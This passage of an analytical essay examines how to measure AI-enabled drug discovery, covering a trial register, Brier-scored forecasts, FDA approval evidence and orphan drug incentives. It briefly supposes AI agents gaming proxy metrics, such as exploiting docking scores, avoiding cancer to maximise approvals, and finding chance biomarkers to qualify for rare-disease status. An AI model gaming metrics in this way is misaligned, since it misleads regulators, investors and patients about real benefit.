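A better early measure is the share of drugs that show efficacy in Phase 2, compared with the share in similar conventional projects. The measure includes only drugs for targets on which no earlier drug has succeeded, so a company can't raise its score by copying proven drugs.

The comparison projects should match the AI projects on disease, type of molecule, starting year, strength of earlier evidence for the target, and whether the molecule had already been tested in people. People with no stake in the result should choose the matches before anyone knows the outcomes, since a company that picks its own comparison group can pick a weak one. Success should mean a useful effect on an efficacy outcome that the company named before the trial, so meeting a safety endpoint would not be enough.

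The main difficulty is that there are too few trials. Suppose conventional projects succeed 36% of the time and AI raises this to 50%, which would be a major advance. A study would need about 195 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. With four conventional projects for every AI project, it would still need about 120 AI projects. Only eight AI-enabled drugs had completed Phase 2 by December 2025, according to the conference abstract. A government or a large investor could therefore eventually use this measure to judge whether AI is helping the industry, but it can't settle whether one company with five drugs is better than another.

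A company could also raise its Phase 2 success rate by testing only the drugs most likely to succeed, so an evaluator needs to know what happened to the drugs that never reached Phase 2.

### A register that keeps failures in the count

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, doesn't record whether AI discovered a drug. A public register could fill the gap if companies entered every candidate at nomination and stated what AI had done in choosing the target, designing the molecule and selecting the disease. They should not be able to change that statement later. Otherwise a company could add the AI label after a success or remove it after a failure.

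The register should track all candidates nominated in the same year as one group. If a company nominated 20 candidates in 2027, its success rate would always be calculated out of 20, even if some were dropped. Suppose ten entered trials, eight passed Phase 1 and three showed efficacy in Phase 2. The company could advertise an 80% Phase 1 success rate, but the register would show that 15% of its candidates had shown efficacy in Phase 2. If a company reported nothing about a drug for, say, 18 months, the register would list the drug as stopped until the company showed otherwise.

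This gives companies a new incentive to nominate fewer candidates, or to delay each nomination until the drug looks safe. Requiring an entry before the first animal safety study would limit the delay. The register should also record how far each drug got and why the company stopped it, because stopping a weak drug early is good practice. Recursion saved money and spared patients a useless treatment by ending REC-994 when the evidence no longer supported it. If investors looked only at the failure count, managers would have a reason to continue developing such drugs.

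Companies may not want to tell competitors which targets they are working on. They could give the full entries to an independent body in confidence and at first publish only the number of candidates.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier rule

Before each trial, a company can also state the probability that its drug will succeed. Investors then learn whether the company can tell good drugs from bad ones, and they may learn this before its success rate is clear. Bristol Myers Squibb already asks Claude for such estimates when planning studies.

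The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier rule. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The score for one trial is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, and the final score is the average over all trials. Lower is better. Here are three forecasters on the same five invented trials:

| Trial | Result | Optimist: forecast (score) | Average forecaster: forecast (score) | Informed forecaster: forecast (score) |
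|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 80% (0.04) | 40% (0.36) | 70% (0.09) |
| B | Failure | 80% (0.64) | 40% (0.16) | 30% (0.09) |
| C | Failure | 80% (0.64) | 40% (0.16) | 40% (0.16) |
| D | Success | 80% (0.04) | 40% (0.36) | 50% (0.25) |
| E | Failure | 80% (0.64) | 40% (0.16) | 20% (0.04) |
| Average score | | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The optimist does worse than someone who gives every drug the same 40% chance. The informed forecaster does best because they give higher probabilities to the drugs that work.

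Under this rule, a forecaster does best on average by being honest. If a company believes that the chance of success is *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term depends on the report, and its minimum is zero, when *p* equals *q*. A company that believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21. If it reports 60% to impress investors, or 0% to look tough-minded, it expects a worse score of 0.30.

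The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), depends on how uncertain the trial's outcome is, so forecasters can improve their scores by choosing trials that are easy to predict. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09 for a trial with a 90% chance of success and 0.24 for a trial with a 40% chance. A company that forecasts only routine Phase 1 trials will therefore look better than one that gives equally honest forecasts for risky Phase 2 trials.

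One remedy is to score forecasts by how much they improve on a simple reference, such as the average success rate for that phase. A company then gets no credit for knowing that most Phase 1 trials succeed. But it can still choose trials for which the reference is obviously wrong. Suppose the reference is 36% for every Phase 2 trial, and a company forecasts only for close copies of approved drugs, which have a 70% chance. Its expected score is 0.21, against 0.33 for the reference, so it improves on the reference by more than a third without any special insight. The company should therefore have to forecast every trial in the register, and the reference should come from matched projects.

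The small number of drugs is a problem here too. If ten drugs each have a 40% chance of success, a company that forecasts 60% for each has a 17% chance of scoring better than one that honestly forecasts 40%, and a 20% chance of tying. Forecasts about intermediate results, such as whether a drug will reach a certain concentration in the blood, would provide more data sooner, but those results are again further from what patients need.

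Outside incentives may also influence a company's forecasts more than the score does. A company that publishes a 30% chance of success could lose its funding, so an independent body should keep forecasts sealed until the trial ends. It should also define success in advance and date each forecast before anyone sees results, as with analysis plans. If a company stops a trial early, the forecast should still count, or managers could cancel trials that were about to prove their forecasts wrong.

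Even a perfect Brier score doesn't mean a company makes good drugs. A company could test 20 hopeless molecules, give each a 1% chance of success, and score almost perfectly when they all fail. Investors could use the forecasts to decide how far to trust a company's claims about its next drug, but they would still need the register to see whether any of its earlier drugs worked.

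## Counting regulatory approvals

Unlike a candidate nomination, an approval comes from an outside regulator that publishes the standard it applies. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes what makes this evidence strong, including a fair comparison group, random assignment to treatment, an analysis plan written in advance and little missing data. The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients, and the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks.

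An AI agent can exploit a docking program in seconds, but it has no such shortcut to regulatory approval. Faking the evidence would be expensive. Pivotal trials are the main trials that support an application, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *One and Done* estimates that a second one can cost $50 million to $500 million and add two to four years. FDA staff also often reanalyse the patient data, and a company that falsifies results risks prosecution.

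Regulatory approvals are much harder to fabricate than docking scores or candidate counts. However, a company can win a genuine approval for a drug that adds little to patients' health, and that approval has the same weight in a simple count as the approval of a cure.

### Eroom's law

The best-known statistic built on approval counts is Eroom's law, which Jack Scannell and colleagues described in 2012. They found that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. This amounts to a roughly hundredfold rise in cost per drug, which Scannell and Bosley later tried to explain. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

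OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of approvals stayed at roughly 20 to 30 a year until about 2010.

Eroom's law describes how efficiently the industry produces approvals, not how efficiently it improves health. Part of the decline in this efficiency comes from past success, because a new drug has to compete with good older ones that became cheap when their patents expired. Generic drugs have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. Patients benefit from cheap generics, but the competition pushes companies towards diseases that are harder to treat, where each approval costs more.

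Since 2010, yearly approvals have roughly doubled, but the number of eligible patients per new drug has declined, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. If approvals rise from 25 to 50 a year while the average drug's eligible patients fall from 200,000 to 100,000, the count doubles but the total number of eligible patients stays at 5 million. Health gains may still have grown if the newer drugs do more for each patient, but the count doesn't measure that.

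### How many approved drugs add benefit

The FDA does not require a new drug to be better than existing ones. It accepts several kinds of comparison, including with a placebo. It also accepts some trials designed to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, though it warns that such a result can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did.

Some countries compare a new drug with existing treatments after approval, mainly to help set prices. In Germany, for example, a company has to show that its drug has added benefit over an appropriate existing treatment on outcomes such as survival, symptoms and quality of life, according to *The impact of additive or substitutive clinical study design*.

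Wieseler and colleagues at IQWiG, the German institute that carries out many of these assessments, reported in 2019 on 216 drugs that had entered the German market since 2011. They found a considerable or major added benefit for 25% and no proven added benefit for 58%. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* covers 632 medicines introduced between 2008 and 2018 and uses ratings from the French health authority, HAS, among others. More than two-thirds had no added benefit. HAS found no added benefit for 88% of products that combine several drugs. The study also cites the French journal *Prescrire*, which rated nearly 2,300 new medicines and new uses between 1981 and 2000 and judged only 3% to be major or important advances.

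A new drug can get a poor rating simply because its maker never ran the right comparison, so these ratings don't prove that most new drugs are no better than old ones. Missing comparisons are common with cancer drugs. *Clinical Benefit, Price, and Regulatory Approval of Cancer Drugs* looked at 50 drugs approved in China and found that 34 (68%) had relied on a single-arm trial, in which every patient takes the new drug. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the drug beats existing treatment.

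Ratings can also improve as evidence accumulates. *Critical analysis of the prescription and evaluation of protein kinase inhibitors* followed 20 cancer drugs assessed by G-BA, the committee that makes the final decision in Germany. The share of ratings that were "no added benefit" fell from 52% at first to 46% by 2020. This drop is modest, so later evidence probably doesn't improve the ratings of most poorly rated drugs. If the French share held for 50 new approvals, fewer than 17 would have a demonstrated advantage over what patients already had.

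### The easiest approvals to win

Pursuing familiar targets raises the number of approvals, just as it raises the number of drug candidates. The FDA's draft guidance could make these follow-on drugs cheaper to develop, because it allows trials of approved drugs in the same class to serve as supporting evidence. That evidence can be stronger when the class has more approved drugs, so the fifth drug in a class may need less new research than the first. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that this could particularly help companies in crowded classes, although relying on a competitor's data can cause patent and exclusivity problems.

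New uses of an old drug are another easy source of approvals. Under the draft guide, the trials that won the first approval can support an application for a closely related disease. If each use counts separately, one molecule can add many approvals to the total. A funder could count only new active ingredients, but that would exclude discoveries like the 2020 finding that dexamethasone, a steroid from the 1950s, prevents deaths from severe COVID-19.

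Approval rates also vary by disease. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that blood disorder drugs are more than four times as likely as cancer drugs to reach approval. An agent told to maximise approvals would have good reason to avoid cancer, regardless of how many patients need better treatment.

Follow-on drugs have value, and the usual insult for them, "me-too drug", is often unfair. They can lower prices. Gilead gave US insurers much larger discounts on its hepatitis C drugs after AbbVie launched a competing treatment in late 2014. Follow-on drugs can also be easier to tolerate, and they give doctors another option when a patient doesn't respond to the first drug, as often happens in depression. Sometimes the later drug is better. Atorvastatin was the fifth statin on the US market, but it lowered cholesterol more than its predecessors at the usual doses and became the world's best-selling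 drug.

Companies also often develop similar drugs at the same time, so the second to reach the market is not necessarily a copy of the first. The case for follow-on drugs is strongest for the second or third in a class, and much weaker for the tenth unless a trial shows an advantage or the price falls.

### What an approval proves

The evidence behind an FDA approval has changed considerably. After Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, the agency usually asked for two positive trials, mainly to guard against a lucky result. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

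Approvals based on a single trial later became the norm. *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals* reports that they made up 20% of approvals in 2016 and 65% in 2022. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 69.4% in 2024. From 2016 to 2024, the share supported by three or more trials fell from 59.1% to 5.6%. The approval counts for those two years therefore cover drugs approved on rather different evidence.

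Suppose 100 drugs enter their final trials. Each trial gives a positive result for 90% of drugs that work and for 2.5% of those that don't, the usual threshold. The table shows the expected results if the regulator looks only at these trials.

| Drugs that really work | Positive trials required | Approvals | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | Two | 24.3 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
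| 30 of 100 | One | 28.8 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 5 of 100 | Two | 4.1 | 0.06 | 1.4% |
| 5 of 100 | One | 6.9 | 2.4 | 35% |

In the first pair of rows, dropping the second trial raises the number of approvals by 18%, although the drugs are the same. Some of that increase is good for patients, because 2.7 of the 4.4 extra approvals are effective drugs that would have failed one of two trials by chance. But a company that reported an 18% rise in productivity would be taking credit for a change in the rules. When few of the drugs work, as in the second pair, over a third of single-trial approvals are mistakes.

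A company can meet the two-trial rule by running trials until two succeed. *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* shows that the antidepressant gepirone won approval in 2023 with positive results in two of 12 efficacy trials. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials out of two, but about a 1 in 29 chance of passing at least two out of 12. Gepirone may well work, since trials of effective antidepressants often fail. But an approval count gives it the same weight as zuranolone, a postpartum depression drug that succeeded in both of its trials.

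### The one-trial default

In February 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs. That evidence can include trials in a related disease, results from similar drugs, laboratory evidence of how the drug works, or patient registries.

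Makary and Prasad argued that researchers now understand biology well enough to judge a drug by more than repeated trials. They said a poor comparison group or a dubious endpoint can produce the wrong answer in four trials as easily as in one, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and suggested that savings could lower prices. They reserved the right to demand more trials, for instance when a drug's mechanism is unclear or a trial measures only a short-term or surrogate outcome. According to BioPharma Dive, they believed that making one trial the formal default would influence companies even though single-trial approvals were already common.

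In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Makary argued that one well-designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. He is right that one trial can protect patients from chance results as well as two ordinary trials do, provided the regulator sets a standard that a useless drug would pass only once in 1,600 times. However, a single trial of any size can't reveal a mistake in how its own investigators chose patients or recorded outcomes, but a second trial run by other people might.

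Much of the criticism was about the process and the lack of detail. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece did not replace an explanation of the data behind the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but wanted more clarification. He noted that over half of approvals were already based on one trial plus supporting evidence.

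In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the consultant Steven Grossman expects only a small rise in single-trial approvals but sees a shift in power, because the FDA must now explain why it wants a second trial. Harpreet Singh, a former head of an FDA cancer division, warns that for common conditions such as diabetes, even one large trial may miss some benefits and risks.

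Makary and Prasad, who wrote the policy, soon left the FDA. Makary resigned in May 2026. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, thought the agency might return to two trials in most cases. The draft guide that the FDA issued in June suggests otherwise, because it describes two routes to approval on one trial. A company can support an ordinary trial with strong evidence from related trials, or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase data. According to the guide, the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work, which is the problem in the last row of the table.

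Arnold & Porter reads the draft as making one trial the new default. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said two other articles by Makary and Prasad were not statements of FDA policy. The one-trial article was not among those discussed. Diamantas is now leaving too, and *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect no permanent head before the end of President Trump's term.

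So the approach remains in place, but it rests on a nonbinding draft. A future commissioner could tighten it, and the number of approvals might then fall without a decline in research quality. The 1997 law would still allow single-trial approvals.

### Zasocitinib

A simple count can also undervalue a drug, as with zasocitinib, the psoriasis drug whose discoverer rejects the "first AI-approved drug" label. Zasocitinib would be the second drug in its class, after Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which has been on the market since 2022. Both block TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027.

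Takeda, the developer of zasocitinib, tested it against Sotyktu. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, a difference of 210 per 1,000 patients treated. Patients tolerated the two drugs about equally well. The table compares zasocitinib with two hypothetical drugs for the same patients.

| Drug | Approval count | Count of first-in-class drugs | Extra patients with clear skin per 1,000, compared with Sotyktu |
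|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalent of Sotyktu | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zasocitinib, if approved | 1 | 0 | 210 |
| New mechanism, same effect as Sotyktu | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Counting only first-in-class drugs is a common way to discourage imitation, but here it would favour the drug with a new mechanism and no extra effect over the one that clears more patients' skin. A new mechanism may help people who don't respond to existing drugs, but novelty is a poor substitute for a direct comparison.

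The comparison is also limited because Takeda sponsored the trial and 16 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for decades. Sotyktu is fairly easy to beat. Some injected antibodies clear the skin completely in at least as many patients as zasocitinib does, so the new drug's added benefit is large for people who want a pill but could be small or absent for people willing to have injections. Zasocitinib had earlier beaten Otezla, another pill (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

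Takeda had a commercial reason to run the trial, since a win could help it take sales from Sotyktu. A metric that counted only approvals would have given it no reason to, because the trial cost money, the drug could have lost, and a win would not have added to the count.

Takeda is also testing zasocitinib in psoriatic arthritis, Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis, vitiligo and the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa. If every trial succeeds and each approved use counts separately, this one molecule will eventually add six to the total.

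### Oversight for a corrected count

A funder or government that wants to keep counting approvals could weight each one by its added benefit. An approval with no demonstrated advantage would count for little or nothing, and new uses of an old drug would go through the same assessment as new drugs. Companies would then have a reason to run comparisons like Takeda's.

Developers would also have a reason to choose weak comparison treatments, such as an outdated drug or a good drug at too low a dose. An independent body should therefore choose the comparison before the pivotal trial starts. It should publish its reasons, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a new pill should be compared with the best pill or the best treatment of any kind. It should also repeat each assessment after about five years and take back the credit if the regulator withdraws the drug.

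The body would need the results of every efficacy trial, including the failures, or it could not distinguish two successes in two trials from two successes in 12. Public registries are too incomplete to provide them. Of 415 studies of drugs approved in 2022, only a quarter had public results when researchers checked in early 2023. Narayan and colleagues note that US law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for late reporting, but that by 2021 the FDA had issued only four notices and collected no fines. A funder could enforce disclosure more effectively by paying only when all results are disclosed.

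To keep the count comparable over time, whoever maintains it has to record how many trials supported each approval and which rules applied. When the rules change, they should estimate how many recent approvals would have passed under the old rules and publish both totals. A company could then no longer present the effect of a looser standard as an improvement in its research.

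## Rewards tied to rare-disease status

A company that depends on approvals or sales has little reason to work on a disease with few patients. The US Congress tried to give companies a reason with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The Act uses rarity as a proxy for neglect, on the assumption that companies will neglect a rare disease unless somebody pays them to work on it.

To get the rewards, a company applies to the FDA for orphan designation, often years before the drug is ready for approval. The application has to show either that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States or that the company can't reasonably expect to recover its costs from US sales. The original Act had only the cost test. Congress added the patient threshold in 1984, and almost every company now uses it, because counting patients is easier than forecasting costs and sales.

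A drug for 199,000 patients can earn every reward in the Act, while a drug for 201,000 normally earns none. The threshold does not depend on how much the drug helps or whether the patients already have a good treatment.

### What companies receive

Congress has added further rewards since 1983, each with its own conditions.

| Reward | What the company gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Seven years without a competing version of the same drug for the same use | Narrowed in February 2026 |
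| Tax credit | 25% of the cost of qualifying trials | In force |
| Fee relief | No FDA application fee, a saving of more than $4 million | In force |
| Priority review voucher, for rare childhood diseases | A faster FDA review of another drug, or cash from selling the voucher | Renewed until September 2029 |
| Exemption from Medicare price negotiation | No negotiated price while every approved use is for a rare disease | Widened in July 2025 |

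The advocacy group Families USA (2025) cites a tax credit of 25% of the cost of human trials. Sertkaya and colleagues report an average cost of $117 million for these trials, which would make the credit about $29 million. Trials for rare diseases are usually smaller, so the typical credit probably is too.

In 2021 a court ruled, in a case brought by Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, that exclusivity protected a drug across the whole rare disease, even if the FDA had approved the drug for only some of the patients. Congress reversed that ruling in February 2026, including for drugs already on the market (Koblitz 2026, *FDA's Getting its Fix*). Exclusivity now covers only the approved use. This ties the reward more closely to the evidence, but a company that wants to protect its drug across a whole disease now needs more approvals.

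The voucher cuts the FDA's review of a drug from ten months to six. The FDA has awarded 63 vouchers across 47 rare childhood diseases since 2012, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that recent sales have brought in $150 million to $200 million each, and that one voucher sold for $205 million in March 2026. That is about seven times the tax credit in the example above. The buyer pays for the chance to launch some other drug four months earlier, so a voucher is worth the same whether the drug that earned it cures a childhood disease or barely helps. Congress has ordered a study of how effective the vouchers are, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026).

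The exemption from price negotiation can be worth far more. Under a 2022 law, Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65, negotiates the prices of some of its costliest drugs. A drug becomes eligible seven years after approval, or 11 if it is a biologic, such as an antibody. The law exempted drugs for a single rare disease, so a company could lose the exemption by testing its drug in a second one. BioCentury's *CBO confirms unexpected costs of Orphan Cures Act* (2025) explains that this gave companies a reason not to invest in rare diseases.

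In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for any number of rare diseases. It also made the seven-year or 11-year wait start only when the FDA first approves the drug for a common disease. KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025) reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects the change to cost Medicare $8.8 billion by 2034. The office's first estimate, $4.9 billion, left out some of the biggest drugs. BioCentury calls the result an unintended windfall for Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson.

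The wider exemption now covers Jakafi, Venclexta and Darzalex, which are each approved for several rare diseases and no common ones. Their makers would lose the exemption if they won approval for a common disease, so they have a new reason not to test the drugs where they might help the most people.

The negotiation programme looks secure. *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* (Kansteiner, 2026) reports that the agency that runs Medicare wrote the programme into regulation in November. The exemption is less settled, because a bill described in *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (Senator Welch's office, 2025) would reverse the 2025 change.

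### How companies meet the threshold

A company can seek rare-disease status for a drug that treats a common disease by dividing the patients into small groups, which is often called slicing. Suppose a disease affects 600,000 Americans, too many for a drug that treats all of them to qualify. If the company tests the same drug in four subgroups of 150,000, each defined by a different blood marker, it could qualify four times and end up treating the same 600,000 people.

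To prevent this, the FDA requires the company to show that some property of the drug, such as its toxicity or the way it works, makes it unsuitable for patients outside the subgroup. The rule depends on the evidence in each application, which the FDA hasn't always checked thoroughly. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* describes a 2018 review of 148 applications by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. In 15% of them, the FDA's reviewers had not verified the company's estimate of patient numbers, and the agency granted 26 designations despite missing information. The GAO also found that applications had nearly tripled between 2008 and 2017.

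Companies can also collect several rare uses for one drug. The cancer drug Avastin had nine, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *GAO Finds Trouble With Orphan Drug Designations*. Each disease may be rare, but nobody adds up the patients across all of them. A company can even start collecting rare uses after the drug has become a mass-market success. Humira, which treats rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, had been on sale for about 15 years when AbbVie obtained another orphan designation for it in 2018. 340B Report, in its account of a government investigation, says fewer than 10% of the Medicare patients who took Humira had a rare disease covered by its orphan status.

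HHS Office of Inspector General's *High-expenditure Medicare drugs often qualified for Orphan Drug Act incentives* (2021) examined 40 of the drugs on which Medicare spent most. Because the sample included only high-spending drugs, the results don't describe orphan drugs in general, many of which sell modestly. But they do show that orphan status is a poor sign of a small market. Pink Sheet's *Orphan Indications In Medicare* mentions a study of 15 top-selling drugs with both rare and common uses, in which only a fifth of spending went on the rare uses.

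A company can also get a drug approved for a rare disease first and add a common one later. Medical Xpress (2021) describes research by Kao-Ping Chua, who calls this the "orphan-first strategy". Trials for a rare disease can be smaller and the FDA accepts weaker evidence, so the first approval is easier to get. The company can set a high price for a small market and try to keep that price when the market grows. Among the top-selling drugs first approved for a rare disease, about 40% of spending was for common diseases.

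These figures don't show what the companies intended. Researchers often try a drug first in the disease where it is most likely to work, and that disease may happen to be rare.

### Keytruda from melanoma to Medicare

Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, which helps the immune system attack tumours, shows how the rewards build up.

1. In 2012 the FDA gave it orphan designation for melanoma, a skin cancer. More than 200,000 Americans live with melanoma, but the designation covered only the later stages, from IIB to IV.
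2. In September 2014 the FDA approved it for advanced melanoma.
3. In October 2015, 13 months later, the FDA approved it for the most common type of lung cancer, which does not count as rare.
4. By 2021 it had a dozen orphan designations, eight of which had led to approvals, according to 340B Report.
5. In 2023 it was the world's best-selling drug. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on it for about 70,000 people, KFF reports, without counting those in private Medicare plans.
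6. In July 2025 Congress delayed the start of its 11-year wait from the melanoma approval to the lung cancer approval. Medicare could otherwise have selected it for negotiation in February 2026. The earliest date is now 2027, with a lower price from 2029.

The first round of negotiations cut prices by 22% on average. A cut of that size on $5.6 billion would save $1.2 billion a year, so a one-year delay is expensive. Bristol Myers Squibb's rival drug Opdivo also gained a year, although its approvals for a rare and a common disease came only about three months apart. Medicare selects drugs once a year, and the later start date fell just after the cut-off.

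In 2014, Merck could not have planned for the delay, because the negotiation programme did not exist until eight years later. Melanoma was also a sensible disease to start with, since the first drug of this general kind had already worked against it. The 2025 change therefore rewarded Merck for something it had done for other reasons, and rewarding past behaviour can't produce new treatments.

Companies developing drugs now can plan for it, although delaying a common use would rarely be profitable. If that use brought in $1 billion a year, a one-year delay would lose $1 billion now to avoid a cut of perhaps $220 million many years later. Companies are more likely to try to win a rare use earlier. They may also look for other ways to postpone negotiation. *Medicare drug price rule may target under-the-skin Keytruda and Opdivo* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a proposed federal rule that would stop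 companies from shielding a drug from negotiation by switching patients from an intravenous drip to an injection under the skin.

### How European regulators treat the same approvals

Europe's orphan drug law has stricter criteria than the American one, so European decisions offer a partial check on American ones. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (*PLOS Medicine*, July), examined all 814 orphan approvals that the FDA granted from 2011 to 2023 and had not later withdrawn. The yearly number rose from 26 to 91. The researchers counted each approved use separately, so one drug could appear several times, and checked what the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had done about the same use by the end of 2023.

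| Result in Europe | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised as an orphan drug | 235 | 29% |
| Authorised without orphan status | 308 | 38% |
| Not authorised | 271 | 33% |

Two European tests help explain the middle row. If patients already have a satisfactory treatment, the company must show that its drug offers a significant benefit over it. For a subgroup defined by a biomarker, the EMA requires the company to show a plausible link between the marker and the condition, and that the drug would not work in patients without the marker. European regulators tightened their interpretation of both tests in 2016. They also recheck a drug's orphan status when they authorise it, by which time there is trial evidence.

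The effect is clearest in cancer, where companies often define groups of patients by a mutation. Of the 353 American orphan approvals for cancer, half were authorised in Europe without orphan status and only a quarter with it. Europe had authorised 11 uses of Keytruda by the end of 2023, none as an orphan drug.

The 308 include drugs whose makers never asked for European orphan status or gave it up, so they don't show that 38% of American orphan approvals are for subsets of common diseases. European law also requires separate authorisations for a drug's orphan and ordinary uses, which is inconvenient for a company that already sells the drug widely. Ding and colleagues had no consistent record of the regulators' reasons, so they can't say how many of the 308 failed a test.

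The European tests explain even less of the bottom row. The researchers traced what happened to the 271 unauthorised approvals, including decisions made up to September 2025:

| Explanation | Approvals |
|---|---|
| The EMA refused authorisation | 9 |
| The company withdrew its application | 11 |
| Authorised, then withdrawn or suspended | 19 |
| Authorised after 2023 | 30 |
| None of these | 202 |

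Ding and colleagues conclude by elimination that companies never sought European authorisation for most of the 202. They suspect commercial reasons, such as lower European prices and the cost of negotiating payment country by country. Approvals held by small companies were much less likely to reach Europe than those held by large companies, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A funder that used European authorisation as a test of quality would penalise small companies for lacking a European sales force.

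### The case for the Act

By Santoro's count, more than 650 treatments for rare diseases have reached patients under the Act, compared with about ten in the decade before it. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because geneticists have since identified the causes of thousands of rare diseases and insurers have been willing to pay very high prices. The total also includes old drugs with new rare uses. But even if the Act caused only a quarter of these treatments, that would be more than 160.

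Many small patient groups also have a real biological basis. In 2017 the FDA approved Keytruda for tumours with a particular fault in DNA repair, regardless of where in the body they started. Such tumours respond unusually well to the drug, so grouping patients by the fault makes more medical sense than grouping them by organ. Comparing results inside and outside a group helps distinguish a real subtype from an arbitrary subdivision of a disease. If a drug shrinks tumours in 50% of patients with a marker and 5% of those without it, the marker identifies patients who are much more likely to respond. If the figures are 50% and 45%, the marker mostly helps the company get under the rare-disease threshold. If the company never tests patients without the marker, neither it nor a regulator can tell which is the case.

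It is hardest to establish what companies would have developed without the rewards, and the available evidence is indirect. In the European data, authorised drugs from small companies had almost three times the odds of orphan status of those from large companies. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that large firms depend less on orphan incentives. Large companies nevertheless held 56% of the American approvals in the study. The 1983 Act may therefore matter most to small companies, while much of the money may go to large ones that would have developed their drugs anyway.

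The rewards can't have led to Humira's invention, but they may have prompted AbbVie to run trials in rare diseases that it would otherwise have skipped. Those trials may have produced useful knowledge, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other diseases but don't know whether it works until it has been tested. Still, seven years of exclusivity seems a large reward for one more trial of a drug that was already a huge success.

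Orphan drugs look less valuable by outside measures. *Uptake of orphan drugs in the WHO essential medicines lists* found that 69 of 603 American orphan drugs, or 11%, were on the World Health Organization's 2021 lists of medicines that every health system should have. But the lists give priority to widespread needs and affordable drugs, so they could easily leave out a superb treatment for 500 people.

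### Santoro's argument about AI

Santoro argues that AI weakens the Act in two ways. Companies can now generate candidate drugs cheaply, so they can seek far more orphan designations, which makes slicing easier to attempt. The cost-recovery test also dates from when discovery was extremely expensive. As that cost falls, more drugs should be able to recover their costs, so Congress ought to re-examine the test.

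This is an argument rather than a finding, since Santoro doesn't count designations by AI companies or name a case of slicing that AI made possible. He describes both effects as changes "at the margins". Some AI-discovered drugs have orphan status, including rentosertib, but the lung disease rentosertib treats is rare without any slicing.

The argument about slicing is plausible for designations, which a company can get before it runs any human trials. It is weaker for the most important rewards, exclusivity and vouchers, because they come only with approval and AI has not made Phase 3 trials cheap. If a company had 50 designated candidates instead of five but could still afford only two trials, the extra designations would add more to its publicity than to its rewards, and investors who count designations would be the easiest to mislead.

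AI could help more directly by finding the subgroups. Suppose a drug works equally well in everybody with a common disease. An agent that searches trial data for markers of response will still find a few by chance, as in the earlier search of 40 biomarkers. The company could pick a marker that fewer than 200,000 patients have and present it as the biological reason for a subgroup, unless the FDA demanded a list of every test the agent ran and a replication of the result.

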